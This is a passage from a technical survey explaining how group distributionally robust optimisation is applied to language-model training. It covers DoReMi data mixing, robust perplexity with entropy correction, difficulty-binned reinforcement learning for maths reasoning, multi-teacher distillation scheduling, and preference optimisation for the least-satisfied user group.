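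The evidence that surrogates do poorly because they are hard to optimise is mixed. On Coloured MNIST, 20 random settings were enough to find IRM networks that average 70.2% accuracy, so the main difficulty was identifying those networks without the test domain. On RxRx1, however, IRM reached only 8.2% against 29.9% for ERM, which suggests that the penalty interfered with learning the task itself.

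On FMoW, the training data seem to matter more than any of the objectives tested. When Koh and colleagues added images from the later years to the training set, ERM's accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. A single predictor can therefore do much better in that region, but neither IRM nor group DRO learned such a predictor from the earlier images.

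## Group DRO in language-model training

Group DRO succeeded on only one WILDS dataset, whose test groups were all in the training data. Developers of language models are often in a similar position, because they train on a known list of sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and decide how much of each to use. Researchers have therefore applied group DRO across text sources, and later across problem difficulties, skills and groups of users.

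### Why raw loss misleads for text

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that a model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added nine news sentences for every review sentence, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Their remedy uses the subpopulation family behind CVaR, but reweights whole topics instead of single sentences. An algorithm sorts the sentences into ten topics by their vocabulary, and the worst case may multiply each topic's share by at most $1/\alpha$. When they weighted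 each sentence separately, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst case could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

A further problem is that some text is inherently less predictable. If $P_z$ is the distribution of text on topic $z$, the expected loss of a model $p_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(P_z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P_z)$ is the lowest loss that any model can achieve on the topic. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the rest of the loss, which better training could remove, so it is the model's regret.

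A topic whose text is hard to predict can dominate the worst-case loss even when the model has almost nothing left to learn about it, just as a hospital with noisy data can.

Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of each topic's entropy from its loss. They get the estimate from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without this subtraction, training concentrated almost entirely on news. The estimates can all be too high by the same amount without changing which topic is worst.

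With 10% reviews in the training data, the full method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news. It did nearly as well as a version given the source corpus of each sentence. Small values of $\alpha$ made training unstable, so the researchers never set it below 0.2. At that value, reviews could make up at most half of the worst-case mixture. A test set of only reviews was therefore outside the family, and the worst-case bound does not guarantee the improvement measured on it.

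### How DoReMi chooses the training data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the data for a model instead of training the model itself. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions of the sources.
2. Train another model of the same size by group DRO, with the reference model's loss subtracted from its own. Record the weights of the sources at every step.
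3. Average the recorded weights and train a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in these proportions.

If $L_i$ is the average loss on source $i$, the objective in the second step is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_i q_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The *excess loss* in brackets resembles regret, but it uses the reference model's loss in place of the lowest achievable one. If the reference model has learned a source badly, the procedure treats that source as unpredictable and gives it too little weight. One remedy is to repeat the procedure with a reference model trained on the new proportions. On a different dataset with eight sources, the proportions settled within three rounds. After two rounds, the model was about as accurate as one trained on proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

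On The Pile, training the two small models, with 280 million parameters each, took 8% of the computation needed to train the final 8-billion-parameter model. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Even so, the large model had lower loss on all 22 sources than one trained with the original proportions. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that learning from the other sources carries over to them.

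Average accuracy on five language tasks, mostly question answering, rose by 6.5 percentage points. The model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The table shows the large model's loss with proportions chosen by small models of different sizes.

| Size of the small models | Loss on the worst source | Average loss over sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (default proportions) | 1.71 | 1.64 |
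| 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

The largest of the small models gave worse proportions than the one with 280 million parameters. Group DRO also trained this largest model poorly, leaving it with a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. The benefit of DoReMi therefore comes from the data proportions, not from the robustness of the model that produced them.

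Subtracting the reference loss matters here too, as accuracy was lower when Xie and colleagues used only the small model's raw loss. *ProMix* (2026) reports the same problem in choosing data for training robots. Without a reference model, group DRO kept shifting weight to the domain with the highest loss, typically the noisiest, and the other domains had little influence on training.

### What later comparisons found

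DoReMi's proportions depend on the size of the small model. *DoGE* (2023) reran DoReMi on seven text sources with small models of three sizes. The share of one collection of web pages was 27% with 60 million parameters and 38% with 82 million or 124 million. On average, a source's share differed by 3.7 percentage points between the two smallest models, compared with 1.5 points for *DoGE*'s own method. DoReMi also took 20.5 to 51.5 hours of computation, while *DoGE*'s method took 4.5 to 10.5.

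*Aioli* (2024) compared methods for choosing data proportions on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The existing methods did worse than sampling every source equally on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. This finding is about such methods in general, not just DoReMi, but it means that a gain on one collection may not carry over to another. Researchers still use DoReMi for comparison. For example, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) includes it in tests on the 17 publicly available sources of The Pile.

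### Grouping reasoning problems by difficulty

After learning from text, a model can improve at mathematics by reinforcement learning: it writes answers to problems, and a program rewards the correct ones. A standard method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which has nothing to do with group DRO despite its name. Its "group" is a set of answers to the same problem. If answer $j$ has reward $r_j$, GRPO gives it the score

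$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and makes answers with positive scores more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, a single correct answer out of four scores 1.73 and each of the others scores $-0.58$.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add group DRO to this method. They track how often the model solves each problem at least once in eight attempts, and use this rate to divide the problems into ten bins, which serve as the groups. A problem changes bins as the model improves, but only after its rate has crossed the boundary by a margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

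The paper tests two adversaries separately. One of them, Prompt-GDRO, controls how strongly each bin influences training. It keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and turns these averages into weights with an exponential formula, as group DRO does. It then multiplies the scores $A_j$ by the weight of the problem's bin.

Rollout-GDRO controls how many answers the model writes per problem. The number can vary from 2 to 12, but the average must stay at 4, as in the baseline. More answers give a less noisy estimate of how to improve the model. If one answer from bin $b$ contributes noise with variance $v_b$, the total noise is smallest when the number of answers per problem in each bin is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best split is 2 and 6 answers, which lowers the average variance to 1.00, from 1.25 with 4 answers each.

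Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 14,000 mathematical problems. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points; the paper's main figures of 9% to 13% are relative improvements over the baseline. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so all of them may be somewhat too high. Both methods generate the same number of answers as the baseline on average, but they add some computation to track the bins and update the weights.

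These are average results, and Prompt-GDRO is only loosely a worst-case method. The scores $A_j$ for each problem add up to zero, so by the paper's formula the main part of the loss is zero just after the model writes its answers, however hard the problem is. It becomes nonzero only as the model changes, so the bin with the highest loss need not be the one where the model fails most often. In the later stages of training, the weight shifted mainly to problems that the model solved in 60% to 90% of sets of eight attempts. Prompt-GDRO thus seems to work by selecting problems that the model is close to mastering, rather than by protecting the hardest bin.

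A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark does measure accuracy on the worst group, which was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on fixed classes of problems, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

### Learning from several teachers

*Distillation* trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) combines three teachers that specialise in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The student writes a response, and the method compares the student's word probabilities with those of the teacher for that subject. The student's loss in a subject is the average difference, measured by the KL divergence. The method must divide a fixed training budget among the three subjects.

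Ordinary group DRO updates add up past losses. If $\ell_d^{(s)}$ is the loss in subject $d$ at step $s$, the weights of two subjects satisfy

$$\log\frac{q_d}{q_{d'}} = \eta\sum_{s}\big(\ell_d^{(s)} - \ell_{d'}^{(s)}\big).$$

Chen and colleagues trace three instabilities to noisy losses and to the way the method compares them.

Noise can determine which subject appears worst. In one run, the worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. With sudden spikes excluded, the gap between the two highest losses was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in more than half the steps. The remedy is to keep the budget close to an equal split unless the differences clearly exceed the noise.

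A brief spike in one subject's loss can also change the allocation permanently, because it stays in the sum. The programming loss once jumped to about 30 times its usual level. The weight on programming rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, although programming was no longer the worst subject. To prevent this, the new method limits each loss to a fixed multiple of its recent median and recalculates the allocation from scratch at every update.

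The last instability is the familiar problem of comparing raw losses, since the teachers produce differences on different scales. With raw losses, the whole budget eventually went to programming. Dividing each loss by its initial value removes the scale but can still mislead. A subject whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then climbs back to 0.3 is getting worse, yet it ranks as better than one that has only fallen from 1.0 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how far each loss has risen above its own lowest value so far, $\ell_d^*$:

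$$h_d = \log(\ell_d/\ell_d^*), \qquad q_d \propto p_d\,e^{\eta h_d}.$$

Here $p_d$ is a starting share that favours subjects whose remaining loss is large and still falling fast. The method also caps $h_d$ and sets a minimum share for every subject.

This definition protects a subject that is getting worse, but not one that never improves beyond a poor level. For the second kind of subject, $h_d$ is zero, and the starting share is low because the loss is not falling.

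The table gives benchmark scores in per cent for a 3-billion-parameter student, averaged over three runs. "Progress-based" is D³-MOPD, an earlier method that favours subjects the same way $p_d$ does.

| Benchmark | Fixed shares | Progress-based | Group DRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 24.9 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
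| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 21.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 21.3 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.0 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

The new method is best on five of the six benchmarks and beats the specialised teachers on all six, but the worst-case step contributes little to this. When Chen and colleagues removed that step, the average score fell by less than 0.02 points, compared with 0.6 points when they removed the protection against noise and 0.3 when they removed the limit on spikes. These comparisons use single runs, but they suggest that most of the improvement comes from handling noisy measurements more carefully.

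### Training for the least satisfied group of users

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. The data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a label marking the one a person preferred. If most of the labels come from one group of people, the model may learn that group's preferences and give too little weight to those of other groups.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest loss over groups instead. They also abbreviate their method to GRPO, although it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization. Let $h$ be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the start of this training, minus the increase for the rejected one. One version of the objective is

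$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_g\big[(h - m)^2\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $m$ is a target margin. The algorithm again raises the weights of groups with high losses.

They tested this version on survey answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and averaged the results over five runs. Adding group weights to the same training lowered the worst group's loss, raised its share of correctly ordered pairs, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups.

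The two groups that gained weight were already the worst before preference training. They are Egypt and Japan if the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries. Japan has the most data of the five, so a shortage of examples would not explain its poor results. The method also lowered the worst group's loss in simulations with two groups of equal size but different preferences, where weighting the groups by size could make no difference. Ramesh and colleagues expect the method to have no significant advantage when the groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

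The experiment avoids the hardest conflict between groups because the question names the country, so the model can learn a different answer for each country instead of one that suits them all. The experiment also treats each country's most popular answer as the preference of the whole country, so it does not protect people who prefer a different answer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) aims to train a single model that satisfies both majority and minority preferences. Ramesh and colleagues describe it as learning a separate reward function for each group and then training the model to be robust across them. In a small test, the model satisfied both criteria, positive sentiment and brevity. These are compatible, since a short answer can also be positive.

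Comparing satisfaction between groups also requires a common scale. The usual preference model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears least satisfied.

### Tasks outside the list

All these methods aim to protect performance on the listed groups. By the mixture argument for group DRO, a low worst-case loss over these groups also means a low loss when their proportions change. This guarantee does not extend to a new kind of text, a new skill or a group of users missing from the data.

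The benefit sometimes extends to domains outside the training data. Oren and colleagues tested their review and news models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews. Perplexity was 4 points lower than with ordinary training, probably because hotel reviews resemble the Yelp reviews used in training. The five tasks used to test DoReMi were also not on its list of sources.

The distillation results are less encouraging. IFBench, which tests 58 types of instruction that were all absent from training, was the only benchmark where the new method did not come first. The method scored 23.1%, slightly below ordinary group DRO (23.4%) and the best competing method (23.7%). Panaganti and colleagues do not systematically test whether their gains survive a change in the kind of problem.

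A better choice of domains might help. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes evidence that carefully defined domains work better than the usual division by source. Xie and colleagues also expect finer domains to increase the gains from DoReMi. But they warn that, with very fine domains, worst-case optimisation can put all its weight on a few extreme examples, as happened when Oren and colleagues gave every sentence its own weight.
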